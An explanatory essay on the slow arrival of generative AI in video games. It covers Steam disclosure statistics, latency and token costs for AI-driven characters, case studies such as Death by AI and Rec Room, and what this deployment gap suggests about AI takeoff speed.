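# Why generative AI reached games slowly, and what that implies for takeoff speed

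## What was expected of generative AI in games, and what takeoff speed means

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing text, images, sound, video or code and produces new material of the same kind. Video games consist of such material, including drawings, 3D models, music, voices, dialogue and program code. Studios make most of it by hand, at great cost, and it has to respond to whatever a player does. Around 2021 and 2022, many investors and designers therefore saw games as one of the technology's natural first uses. They expected cheaper games and new kinds of play, with characters that converse freely and worlds that take shape as the player moves through them. Studios have since used the tools in production. Thousands of games on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, now disclose some use of generative AI, but the new kinds of play have been slow to arrive.

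Much of the early optimism rested on *AI Dungeon*, a 2019 text adventure in which the player types any action and a model writes what happens next. By early 2021 it had 1.5 million monthly users, according to its maker, Latitude. Dealessandri, in *Latitude raises $3.3 million for its AI platform*, reported that the venture capital firm NFX had led an investment in the company. Latitude was also promising that its technology could sharply cut the cost of the biggest productions, according to Game World Observer.

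Five years later, the game designer Frank Lantz looked for successors in *Why No AI Games?* and found few. *AI Dungeon* had peaked in 2021. *Death by AI* is a party game in which a model decides which players survive a scenario, and in *Suck Up!* the player is a vampire who must talk AI characters into opening the door. Readers added *Infinite Craft*, a browser game about combining words, which Lantz liked, but he kept his verdict that "we haven't seen anything to speak of". Even the investor NFX (2026) had begun to explain the delay, attributing it partly to founders who had not yet broadened their idea of what a game could be. It judged that the opportunity for such games had opened only in the past year.

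### The forecasts

The most sweeping forecast came from another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. In *The Generative AI Revolution in Games*, Gwertzman and Soslow (2022) argued that generative AI would affect games more than any other entertainment, because games use the most kinds of material and are the most interactive. They pointed to *Red Dead Redemption 2*, which took nearly eight years and nearly $500 million to make. One developer had told them that a piece of concept art, the painting that sets a game's look before production, now took an hour instead of three weeks. They expected such savings to lead to commercially viable games from studios of one or two people, more releases every year, and new genres that depend on generating content in real time.

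They put no dates on any of this, so their forecast is hard to prove wrong. Their showcase was *Microsoft Flight Simulator*, for which an AI system turned satellite photographs into a 3D model of the entire Earth. No team could have built that model by hand, but it was made before play began, and the player still flies a plane.

Their colleague Jonathan Lai (2023), in *The NeverEnding Game*, separated the two hopes and expected new kinds of play to be the larger one. His main example was an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google filled a small pixel-art town with 25 characters and let ChatGPT guide what each of them did. The researchers suggested only that one character wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, asked each other out and turned up together two days later. In the firm's own survey, 61% of game studios planned to experiment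 with AI versions of non-player characters (NPCs), which are controlled by software instead of a player. Lai acknowledged several obstacles, including that those two days in the town had cost the researchers thousands of dollars in computing. David Holz, who runs the image-generation company Midjourney, thought in 2022 that consoles might generate entire game worlds in real time by 2032, as The Decoder reported.

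Consultancies were more cautious about new kinds of play and more precise about production. The most widely repeated figure comes from Bain & Company's *Generative AI will contribute to more than half of video game development* (2023), which surveyed 25 executives. They expected AI's share of development to pass half within five to ten years. GamesBeat's *Generative AI will account for half of game development* put the share at the time at under 5%. The forecast is for 2028 to 2033, so it is too early to call it wrong. Only 20% of the executives thought AI would lower costs.

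It is also unclear what would count as half. According to Bain's press release, AI will "support" more than half of the process, while according to its longer brief, *How Will Generative AI Change the Video Game Industry?*, AI could "manage" more than half. A studio whose artists sketch with an image generator and whose programmers use a coding assistant might meet the first standard today, but the second would require AI to run most of the work.

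In December 2023 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked game publishers similar questions. It found that 58% expected features such as interactive NPCs to be a key benefit of generative AI, so people raising money for start-ups were not the only ones hoping for new kinds of play. Of the small independent publishers, 43% were running trials, but only 23% of the "AAA" publishers, those with the largest budgets, had reached a pilot. Although 68% of studios expected savings, only 10% of respondents expected budgets to shrink. BCG concluded that studios would spend the savings on bigger games.

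### Content made before release and content made during play

Separating two uses of AI in games clarifies most disagreements about it. Valve, which owns Steam, requires developers to declare both and defines them in its *Content Survey*. Pre-generated content is anything developers create with the help of AI tools during development. Live-generated content is anything AI tools create while the game is running.

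Goodgame Studios used AI to pre-generate levels for a tile-matching puzzle game, *Home & Garden: Design Makeover*. The studio finished these levels before release, and BCG reports that the game launched on time with 16 times as many levels as the studio would have made by hand. The text in *AI Dungeon* is live-generated, because AI writes everything after the opening in response to the player's actions. NPC dialogue can be generated either way. Writers at the publisher Ubisoft have used a tool called Ghostwriter to draft NPCs' background chatter, which they then edit, so that dialogue is pre-generated. The Chinese publisher NetEase announced NPCs for its *Justice Online* mobile game that chat with players through generative AI, so their dialogue is live-generated.

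With pre-generated content, a studio can check every item, throw out the bad ones and pay for the work once. With live-generated content, players see items that nobody at the studio has checked, and the cost grows with every hour of play. Valve's rules also distinguish between the two. Its reviewers treat pre-generated material like any other material in a game, but developers of live-generated games must also describe the guardrails that keep the AI from producing illegal content. Developers' answers go into a disclosure label, a notice on the game's store page about its use of AI. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules*, Valve narrowed the disclosure requirement in January 2026, so developers no longer have to mention tools such as coding assistants.

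Neither category covers procedural generation, the much older practice of building levels or items from hand-written rules and randomness. *Rogue* used it to make dungeons in 1980, and *Minecraft* uses it to make landscapes today. Both games generate this content during play, but without a model trained on data.

When a player types an action in *AI Dungeon*, the game sends it, along with the story so far, to a large language model (LLM), a generative model that has been trained on a vast body of text and can write and converse. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. Each run uses computing power, which providers charge for by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A 90-word reply is about 120 tokens, and the model must also process the tokens of the story so far.

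Latency is the wait between the player's input and the game's response. *AI Dungeon* at first disguised it by scrolling text slowly up an old-fashioned green-on-black screen, according to *2019*, an essay on the game. A local model runs on the player's own machine, which avoids server costs and network delay, but it has to be small enough for that machine.

### Takeoff speed

People who forecast the course of AI as a whole also study how long a technology takes to go from possible to common. They use the term takeoff speed, which loosely means how quickly AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes two kinds of takeoff. The capability takeoff is how fast the abilities of AI systems improve as they approach and pass those of humans. The other is how fast AI's effect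 on the world grows, which is called the economic takeoff when the effect is on output and income.

The best-known test of takeoff speed is economic. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the safety of advanced AI, proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In the wording AI Impacts quotes, an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 24 years. Doubling in eight years takes growth of 9% a year, doubling in four takes 19%, and doubling in one takes 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore go through a period of growth about six times as fast as today's before growth sped up further, while a fast takeoff would skip that period. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*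 argues that people wrongly hear "slow" as a claim that powerful AI is further off.

Davidson restates the test as the ratio of one doubling time to the next. If output took 24 years to double, then eight, then two, then one, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. In estimates of past world output, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913, a period that includes the industrial revolution, all had ratios between 2 and 3. AI Impacts found one plausible case above 4, around the adoption of farming.

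Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, prefers to measure takeoff speed by capability. His measure is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The 20% starting point is already large. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth about $10 trillion a year.

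Davidson guesses that training the more capable system takes about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). If human investment alone multiplied effective compute by about 3.2 each year, crossing the gap would take eight years. A fuller model, in which AI does a growing share of the research, gives five years, and running it many times with uncertain inputs gives a median of about three. Davidson's personal estimate is also three years, with a one-in-ten chance of less than four months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twenty years.

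All of these figures are about what AI *could* do. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model ignores the lag between developing a system and deploying it, and stresses that either the capability takeoff or the economic takeoff could be faster. If regulation and other bottlenecks held back very capable AI and eased only over decades, a fast capability takeoff would lead to a slow economic one. If firms adopted each generation of AI more quickly than the last, the economic takeoff would be faster than the capability takeoff.

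Steady growth in AI can still look sudden in the wider economy, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives starts at 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest stands still. Total output grows by 1% in the first year, which few people notice, and by 39% in the seventh, even though the AI part's pace has not changed. Economists' forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

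The slow arrival of live-generated games is a deployment gap, the time between AI being able to do something and being widely used for it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, closes such gaps. A deployment gap bears directly on the economic takeoff, because output rises only when people use AI, but it doesn't bear directly on the capability takeoff. Language models could hold a conversation in character years ago, and they kept improving whether or not studios used them for game characters.

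The gap in games is still indirectly relevant, though, because of how Davidson defines "readily". A task counts only if adapting to AI would be profitable and firms could do it within a year of making it a priority. A talking NPC that costs more to run than it earns, or that players do not want, fails that condition even if the model can produce every line. The gap's implications for capability therefore depend on what caused it.

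## How much generative AI is in games by late 2026

Pre-generated content went from rare to ordinary on Steam in less than three years. About 1.7% of games released in January 2024, the month Valve's disclosure rule took effect, carry a label. The share was 26.4% for October 2025 and 49.9% for October 2026. In November 2026 it reached 53% (2,790 of 5,253 new games), according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). Live-generated content is still rare, and developers disclose it for only 2% to 3% of labelled games.

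The figures up to October come from a Reddit user who counted the AI flags in Steam's data for about 63,600 games released since January 2024. The fullest account of this count is 松本 (2026), *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, on the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp. The count is an amateur one, and 3DM's *2026年10月Steam新作AI内容比例升至49.9%* (2026) cautions that the available material includes neither a data table nor a full method. But the count agrees closely with SteamDB, an independent database of Steam's catalogue and the source of the November figure.

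A label shows only that the developer used AI somewhere in making a game. Output Lag points out that this could mean one texture or nearly everything. So half of new games carrying a label is a much weaker claim than the forecast by Bain's executives that AI would do half the work of development.

Developers also fill in Valve's form themselves, and nobody audits most of the answers. McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, thinks the true share is almost certainly higher, because developers who fear a backlash keep quiet. Since January 2026, developers have not had to disclose coding tools either. The form also causes a smaller overcount, because it covers store pages and marketing as well as the game. In the Reddit count, 8% of the labelled games used AI only on the store page.

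### Why the counts for 2025 disagree

Published figures for 2025 run from 10% to 24%, mostly because people counted different sets of games.

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) gives the lowest share, 10.3%. It started from Steam's full list of applications, which had 158,899 entries. Ichiro Lambe, a developer who helped Valve set up its experimental Steam Labs, had counted just under 115,000 games on the store in July 2025, according to PC Gamer's *The brainbox behind Valve's Steam Labs says the number of Steam releases*. The longer list therefore probably includes many entries that other counters leave out. The paper also counted fewer labelled games, 5,970 against the 7,818 Lambe had already found. Both differences lower the share. Lambe's own figure for 2025 releases up to that July was a little under 20%.

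GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* gives 20.1% for 2025. It leaves out 9,368 games, either because they are adult-only and their store pages require a signed-in account, or because their pages have gone. SteamDB's totals, which GamesRadar+ published in *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* on 1 December 2026, show AI labels on 4,677 of 21,170 releases in 2025, or 22.1%. SteamDB counts about 1,770 more games than GaugeDB, and 786 of those have labels. If the extra games are mainly adult-only, their makers disclose AI about 44% of the time, roughly twice the normal rate for that year. The same subtraction for 2024 gives 21%, against a normal rate of 11%.

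The fifth count, *Three years of AI on Steam*, is a census of 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. It is by fragwyz, a name used by Sulka Haro, who runs the studio Mainframe Industries, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*.

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazzaz and Cooper | 5.6% | 10.3% | – |
| fragwyz | 10.9% | 19.9% | 30.8% (to July) |
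| GaugeDB | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% |
| SteamDB, in GamesRadar+ | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% (to 1 December) |
| Reddit user, in 松本 | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% (to October) |

Nobody has explained why the Reddit user's 2024 and 2025 figures are one or two points above SteamDB's. Except for Bazzaz and Cooper's, the counts agree on the share to within a few points, and all of them show it roughly doubling from 2024 to 2025.

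The figures for past years also rise over time, because developers can add a label long after release. Using archived copies of store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the labelled games with significant revenue got their label late. *Crime Scene Cleaner* got its label 20 months after it came out. These late labels cluster around January 2026, when Valve rewrote the rule.

### The growth rate

Odds measure speed better than a share does, because they can keep doubling while a share can't exceed 100%. Here the odds are the labelled share divided by the unlabelled share, or the number of labelled games for each unlabelled one.

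The odds were 0.0173 (0.017 ÷ 0.983) in January 2024, 0.359 (0.264 ÷ 0.736) in October 2025, and 0.996 (0.499 ÷ 0.501) in October 2026. They grew 20.7-fold over the first 21 months, which is 4.37 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. Over the next 12 months they grew 2.78-fold, which is 1.47 doublings, or one every 8.1 months.

January 2024 is a bad month to start from, and doing so makes adoption appear to slow sharply. In the census by fragwyz, the share jumps from about 1% to about 7% in February 2024, when the first games submitted under the new rule reached the store. That jump happened because studios started declaring their AI use, not because they used it seven times as often within a month. From 7% in February 2024 to 26.4% in October 2025, the odds that a game declared AI use doubled only about every nine months. This estimate is rough because it mixes two counts, but SteamDB's yearly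 totals give a similar result. They put the odds at 0.14 for 2024, 0.28 for 2025 and 0.71 for 2026 up to 1 December, so the doubling time was about 11 months between the first two years and about nine between the last two.

So most of the apparent slowdown comes from developers learning the rule in early 2024. Since then the odds have doubled every eight to eleven months, with no clear sign of slowing.

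In July 2026 fragwyz projected that games labelled as using generative AI would reach half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, extending the trend with both a straight line and a curve that levels off near 50%. They reached half four months later. fragwyz had called the projection a scenario, not a forecast.

### More games, few of them played

Labelled games also account for most of the growth in Steam's catalogue. In fragwyz's census, unlabelled releases rose from about 1,030 a month to about 1,320, while labelled ones rose from about 13 to about 530. Labelled games therefore made up 517 of the 807 extra games a month, or 64%. That share ranges from 60% to 90% depending on the time window. In SteamDB's totals, which show 18,409 games released in 2024 and 29,554 in the first eleven months of 2026, labelled games make up 91% of the increase.

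That does not mean AI caused 91% of the increase. Some of these developers would otherwise have released a game with bought or home-made art and no AI use to declare. But some unlabelled games may exist only because of AI. Steam added an average of about 1,480 unlabelled games a month in the first ten months of 2026, and 2,463 in November. Part of that jump may come from developers who wrote their games with coding agents and no longer have to disclose it.

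Very few of the extra games earn anything. fragwyz estimated sales with a common rule of thumb, 30 copies per review, and multiplied by the list price. The estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the pattern is extreme enough to hold despite that error. The top 1% of games earn about 94% of the revenue. About 28% of games have no reviews, and the median game among those with reviews made about $300, the rule's estimate for a $10 game with one review.

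Those figures combine labelled and unlabelled games. Labelled games do worse than GamesRadar+ suggested when it took the figures to mean that games using AI are just as likely to fail as others. When fragwyz compared games released in the same month, labelled ones reached 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, only about 55% as often as unlabelled ones, a ratio that had not improved in two years. Labels are also more common among less-reviewed games in the Reddit count, where 47% of 2026 releases with fewer than ten reviews carry one, compared with 14% of those with a thousand or more.

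In June 2026, about a fifth of the entries in Steam Next Fest, Valve's festival of demos for upcoming games, had generative AI labels (Washenko, 2026, *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*). The share among games released at the time was higher, at about a third.

AI-labelled games make up a smaller share of sales than of titles, though not a negligible one. fragwyz put them at 3% to 6% of copies sold in 2024 and at 10% to 27% from late 2025 on. The range is wide because sales depend on a few hits. In a typical quarter, the two best-selling labelled games earn 45% to 79% of labelled games' revenue. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) reports Lambe's estimate that labelled titles had grossed about $660 million combined by late 2025. Steam took in $17.7 billion in 2025, so even if the whole $660 million had come in that year, it would have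 been under 4% of Steam's revenue.

The best-selling games with AI content use it sparingly. Lambe's list of bestsellers, which PC Gamer published in July 2025 with estimated sales, starts with *My Summer Car*, at 2.5 million copies. Its AI content is some paintings on the walls of the main house. *Liar's Bar*, at 1.3 million, uses AI for its characters' voices. Neither game sold because of AI, and the same must be true of many others on the list. fragwyz also compared the disclosure texts of 138 labelled games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 that had flopped. Of the flops, 72% mentioned AI images, against 57% of the successes. The successes were three times as likely to declare AI voices (24% against 8%) or translation (18% against 6%). Translation and voices add to a game that already exists, while AI art is often a substitute for an artist the developer never had. However,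 a studio that can pay for translation into many languages probably had more money to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence of which uses help a game sell.

### Games built from prompts

Disclosure labels are a poor guide to the use of "vibe coding", which may be the biggest change of 2026. Vibe coding means describing a program to a language model and letting the model write it, which lets someone who cannot program release a game. Valve's form asks about content that players see or hear, so a developer who has a model write all the code and buys the art has nothing to declare.

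Outside Steam, the number of game pages created each day on itch.io, a store where anyone can publish, doubled from about 3,000 in early August 2026 to about 6,000 at the end of October, 松本 reported. Downloads and purchases did not double. When asked the reason for the increase in pages, itch.io's official account invited people to guess.

On Steam, releases rose from 2,887 in September to 5,253 in November, more than in all of 2016. Valve cancelled its February 2027 Next Fest, saying the jump in submissions had caused long delays in reviewing games. Valve's announcement didn't mention AI, as Output Lag noted, and no count separates prompt-built games from the rest. The circumstantial evidence that AI contributed is still strong, because the numbers rose fastest on the two stores with the lowest barriers to entry, while coding models were improving quickly.

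Few people have played most of these games. Of the 11,127 games, demos and expansions Steam added in November, only 1,925 (about 17%) ever had more than ten people playing at once, according to figures from the research firm Alinea Analytics quoted by GamesRadar+. fragwyz adds that games take a long time to make, so those built with the latest models were mostly still in development in mid-2026. The failure of 2025's labelled games is therefore weak evidence about what current tools can do.

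### What the large studios use

Use is more moderate among people who make games for a living. The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 professionals for its 2026 report, and 36% of them used AI tools at work. Madanamootoo and Alla, who both co-founded AI companies, point out that use was uneven. At publishers, support teams and marketing firms, 58% used the tools, compared with 30% of studio production staff. Upper management used them more (47%) than junior staff did (29%). After two years of general access to capable models, AI had become a normal office tool in the games business, but most production staff still didn't use it.

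Some expensive games carry AI labels, including *Crimson Desert*, *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*, according to GamesRadar+. Studios' explanations are usually vague and defensive. fragwyz found that 59% of successful games' disclosures hedged with words such as "assist" or "supplementary", compared with 41% for flops. fragwyz also found that big publishers relied on stock statements that the team may have used generative AI.

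Studios that have been specific about their AI use have tended to describe early work that players never see. Capcom's technical director Kazuki Abe described a system that takes a written idea and returns hundreds of variations on it, which the company uses to produce "hundreds of thousands of unique ideas" for its games, according to the critical blogger Griffiths. Crystal Dynamics labelled its remake of *Tomb Raider* as using AI while presenting the finished content as human-crafted. *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* remarks that such a game should not have needed a label under the January 2026 rules. Large studios may therefore over-declare to be safe, while small ones may under-declare, so their labels don't mean the same thing.

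### What has shipped with a live model

Two people have sorted the labels by use, with similar results. In the Reddit count, art appears in 63% of labels, text or translation in 30%, music in 21%, code in 16%, voices in 7% and content generated during play in 3%. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a page on a game-discovery site, covers every game on Steam, old and new. It lists content generated during play in 410 of 18,364 labelled games, or 2.2%. That is 0.3% of the 155,371 games released on the store. AI in the design of levels or worlds, the use closest to the endless games investors had pictured, is mentioned in the labels of only 149 games.

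Some of the live uses are for moderation rather than new kinds of play. *Comedy Night*, one of Lambe's examples, uses AI during play to check for offensive names and for offensive images that players upload as stage backgrounds.

*AI Roguelite* is closer to the original hope, because a model generates its text, images and sound effects as the player goes along. By July 2025 it had 432 reviews, 82% of them positive. PC Gamer quotes one that praises the game for allowing a story in which a homeless man becomes a mage and strikes a deal with the Burger King. By fragwyz's rule of thumb, 432 reviews correspond to about 13,000 copies, which is enough for one developer to live on and about half a percent of what *My Summer Car* sold. PC Gamer also says that anyone who buys a game with "AI" in the title is already well disposed to it, so a general audience would probably rate it lower.

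The best-known live-generated game on Steam is *inZOI*, a life simulation from the Korean publisher Krafton, with estimated sales of 500,000 by the same date. Players can generate clothing patterns and 3D household objects from typed descriptions, and animations from uploaded videos. Its sales show that a large audience will accept a live model in a commercial game, but people may have bought it for other reasons, since they can run a household in the game without ever opening the generator.

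Other large publishers have added similar features. Krafton announced a talking AI teammate for its shooter *PUBG* in January 2025, and the Chinese martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet* lets players type freely to some of its characters. Both games would work without these features.

Steam's figures miss some of the most important live-generated games, because many started elsewhere. *AI Dungeon* found its players outside Steam, *Infinite Craft* runs in a browser, and NetEase's *Justice Online* put its chatting characters on phones. Games outside Steam have no equivalent of Valve's label, so the 0.3% covers only one store. Still, a wider count would have to find a great many more such games to raise the share much. *AI Dungeon*, the largest game in which a live model supplies the whole experience, peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and with a model far weaker than ones that now cost less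 to run.

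## The explanation from cost and delay

A line of dialogue that a model writes during play costs the studio money every time and makes the player wait, while a scripted line plays at once and costs nothing to play back. Marek Rosa, who runs the studio that makes *Space Engineers* and had by then spent four years on AI characters, put cost first in *Why haven't we seen any mainstream games utilizing LLM-driven AI NPCs?* (Rosa, 2024). He pointed out that somebody has to pay for thousands of tokens per hour for every player.

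### One spoken exchange

Suppose a player asks an innkeeper, out loud, where the thief went. The game waits for a pause, to be sure the player has finished, and turns the sound into text. It puts that text into a prompt along with a description of the innkeeper, rules about what the character may reveal, the state of the quest, a summary of earlier meetings and the conversation so far. The language model must process all of this before producing its first word. A speech synthesiser then voices the reply, and an animation system moves the innkeeper's face to match.

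*A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) gives a time for each stage of one such system. Waiting for the pause takes 1 second, rewriting text to fit the character's personality 1.03, the reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o 1.16, predicting the character's emotion 0.61, synthesising the speech 0.4 and buffering the facial animation 0.5. The total is 4.7 seconds, or 5.14 with the smaller Llama 3 8B in place of GPT-4o. Even if the model replied instantly, the player would still wait about three and a half seconds. The system covers the gap with an animation of the character thinking.

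A leaner design can start replying in under a second. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on voice agents that talk to patients, allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for noticing the end of a sentence and transcribing it, about 500 for the model's first word, and 100 to 200 for the first sound of the reply. The total is 0.75 to 1 second, and delays under a second tend to feel fluid. This budget covers only the start of the reply, because the voice can begin while the model is still writing.

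Long conversations are slower, because the game sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) describes a virtual-reality interrogation scene in which the model was, on average, the slowest stage in producing a reply, and it got slower as the questioning went on. The longest wait was more than 24 seconds.

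### Measured delays

*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026, *IEEE Transactions on Games*) maps the research on game characters that use large language models. It covers 42 papers published between January 2022 and February 2026, which met its criteria and passed a quality check after a screening of 377 records from three academic databases. Only 20 of the 42 are about characters that players meet. The others study software agents more broadly, many of them in *Minecraft*. Delay is a concern in 32 of the papers, but only seven give figures for it.

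Their headline range, 2.6 to 15 seconds, comes from just three systems, all of which ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. The 15-second delay occurred in a GPT-4 game in which 40% of participants named the wait as a problem. The 2.6-second figure comes from GROMIT, where the model writes new game behaviour as code during play, so it doesn't measure conversation. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o in GROMIT cut the delay from 10.6 to 5.2 seconds in one test scene and from 5.6 to 2.6 in another.

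Newer systems usually answer in one to two seconds. *Wait for It* (2026) describes a virtual café where the player chats with a childhood friend. The character runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and cloud speech services, and a full round trip takes 2.0 seconds on average. Some newer models take in speech and produce speech directly, without the steps in between. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, one such model, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, takes 1.12 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 at a high one. The faster setting scores 71.8% on a test of spoken reasoning, compared with 96.6% for the slower one. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists three models that begin to speak in under 0.6 seconds.

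A good home computer can respond about as quickly as a cloud service. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an average response time of 1.47 seconds with speech recognition and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on an RTX 4090, then a top-end gaming card.

Generating video of a character's face adds to the delay. *AVTR-1* (2026), on video avatars, uses a target of 1.5 seconds for a spoken reply and finds that a typical voice system takes 1.29 seconds before any face appears. *Runway Characters* (2026) measures another 0.56 seconds between Runway's video characters receiving the voice and showing it on a moving face. Most games can avoid this extra delay by animating a 3D model of the character.

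Text generation is now the smallest part of the delay. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a 70-billion-parameter model running at 1,500 tokens per second on specialised chips, which would write a 100-token reply in 0.07 seconds. The rest of the delay comes from the pause at the end of the player's sentence, the network and the speech stages.

A delay of one or two seconds spoils quick banter during a gunfight. It matters much less in a detective game, a text adventure or a turn-based game, and typed conversation needs no speech stages. If delay were the main barrier, live models should be common in slow games and rare in fast ones.

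### The bill for a million players

Mian and colleagues calculate that a million daily players making 50 exchanges each would produce 50 million model calls a day. None of the papers they reviewed estimates what that would cost, but current price lists make it easy to do so. The estimate here assumes that each exchange takes 2,000 tokens of input, enough for the character, the rules, the quest and the recent conversation, and 100 tokens of output, or about 75 words. It also assumes that the model answers without hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output.

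OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its small model, GPT-6 Luna, and $2 and $10 for the mid-sized GPT-6 Sol (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Its strongest model costs $8 and $40 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). An exchange with 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens therefore costs $0.00025 with Luna. Someone who plays every day has 1,500 exchanges a month.

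| Model | One exchange | One daily player, per month | A million daily players, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.00025 | $0.38 | $375,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.005 | $7.50 | $7.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, with prompt caching | $0.0086 | $12.90 | $12.9 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.02 | $30 | $30 million |

With prompt caching, the provider reuses its earlier work on the unchanged parts of a prompt. The row in the table assumes that caching covers 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens, which then cost $0.40 per million instead of $8. A generated voice would cost extra in every row.

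A studio keeps about $14 from a $20 game after Steam's standard 30% cut. That pays for about three years of daily conversation with Luna, or two weeks with Astra at full price. So a studio can afford a small model even in a game that players buy once, as long as most of them eventually stop playing. The best model is too expensive for almost any game.

Free-to-play games earn their money from the minority of players who buy subscriptions or items. If a studio keeps 70% of a $7.99 monthly subscription, about 7% of its daily players have to subscribe to pay for Luna. With Sol, the studio would lose money even if every player subscribed.

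### One-off sales and running costs

Once a studio has sold an ordinary single-player game, further play costs it next to nothing. If the game uses a live model, the studio keeps paying as the buyer plays, with no further income after the sale, so the most devoted players cost the most. In *AI Game Business Model Question*, a post on a Google developer forum, one developer described a conversational role-playing game that lost more money the longer people played. Neither a flat price nor a subscription would fix this, the developer wrote, because players differed so much in how long they talked. The developer's best idea was for players to use their own paid access to the model, which few people would do for a game.

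*Death by AI* ran into this problem within days of its launch. Playroom, a company with six employees, released the game on the chat service Discord, using OpenAI's models for the text and ElevenLabs for the voice. Three days later the game had 700,000 daily players, according to Inworld, the supplier Playroom later switched to. Playroom wrote that it had spent nearly $30,000 in the first few days and would have been finished in a week with the original set-up.

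That is only about four cents for each of those 700,000 players, but it was still too much because almost none of them paid. Discord reports that the game reached 10 million players in its first month and gained thousands of subscribers, so at most roughly one player in a thousand subscribed. Cost was also linked to delay. So many requests were queuing at the suppliers that players began to joke about how long they had to wait.

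The game survived. Playroom negotiated volume deals, spread requests over several models and, according to Inworld, became profitable. Inworld is one of Playroom's suppliers and has an interest in this account, but Playroom also credits several other suppliers with helping it to scale.

The social game *Rec Room* had the same trouble with Maker AI, an AI building tool included in a $7.99 subscription. Early users made more than 300 prompts on average, and Sacra's *Maker AI Costs Exceed RR+ Revenue* found that one such user cost more per month than a subscriber brought in. The game's developer removed the tool from the subscription. It then announced that the game would close on 1 June 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Rec Room Shutting Down June 1* blamed the cost of AI. But the company's statement said only that its costs had always overwhelmed its revenue, without singling out AI, so the closure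 is weak evidence about live models.

### Remedies and what they give up

Smaller models are the most common remedy, and 14 of the 42 papers in the mapping study used them. They are faster and much cheaper, but they produce worse characters. *Killer on Board*, a murder mystery, ran on a 3-billion-parameter model that its makers found too weak to give the characters distinct personalities. No paper in the study measured how quality falls as the model shrinks. Playroom has rough evidence from its players, who wrote in within minutes whenever it tried a different model in *Death by AI* to ask why the game wasn't funny any more.

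Running a model locally shifts the cost to the player, who needs the hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 5 bits per parameter takes up 5 gigabytes of graphics memory. Many gaming cards have only 8 gigabytes, and the game needs most of that for graphics. A studio that relies on a local model therefore either shuts out players with older machines or designs around the weakest model it can accept. This trade-off is getting easier. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A text adventure could already use one of these models, because the game itself needs little from the graphics card.

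Storing and reusing answers, known as caching, works when many players ask for the same thing. It suits *Infinite Craft* because every player who combines fire with water can get the same stored result. Caching doesn't help *Death by AI*, where every round is a new story about something the players have just typed. Playroom's chief executive, Tabish Ahmed, said there was "no opportunity for caching to save on costs".

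The cheapest remedy is to run the model before release. The mapping study describes a system called BPST, in which a model writes several versions of each line in different emotional tones. During play, a simple algorithm picks between them according to how the player reacts, which takes less than a second and needs no inference. But the player can no longer say anything the writers did not plan for, and by Valve's definitions such a game contains only pre-generated content. Cost therefore pushes developers towards pre-generated content, which may explain some of the difference between pre-generated and live-generated content in Steam's figures. Lantz describes the same pressure on designers, who try to call the model as little as possible.

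### Shared worlds and generated worlds

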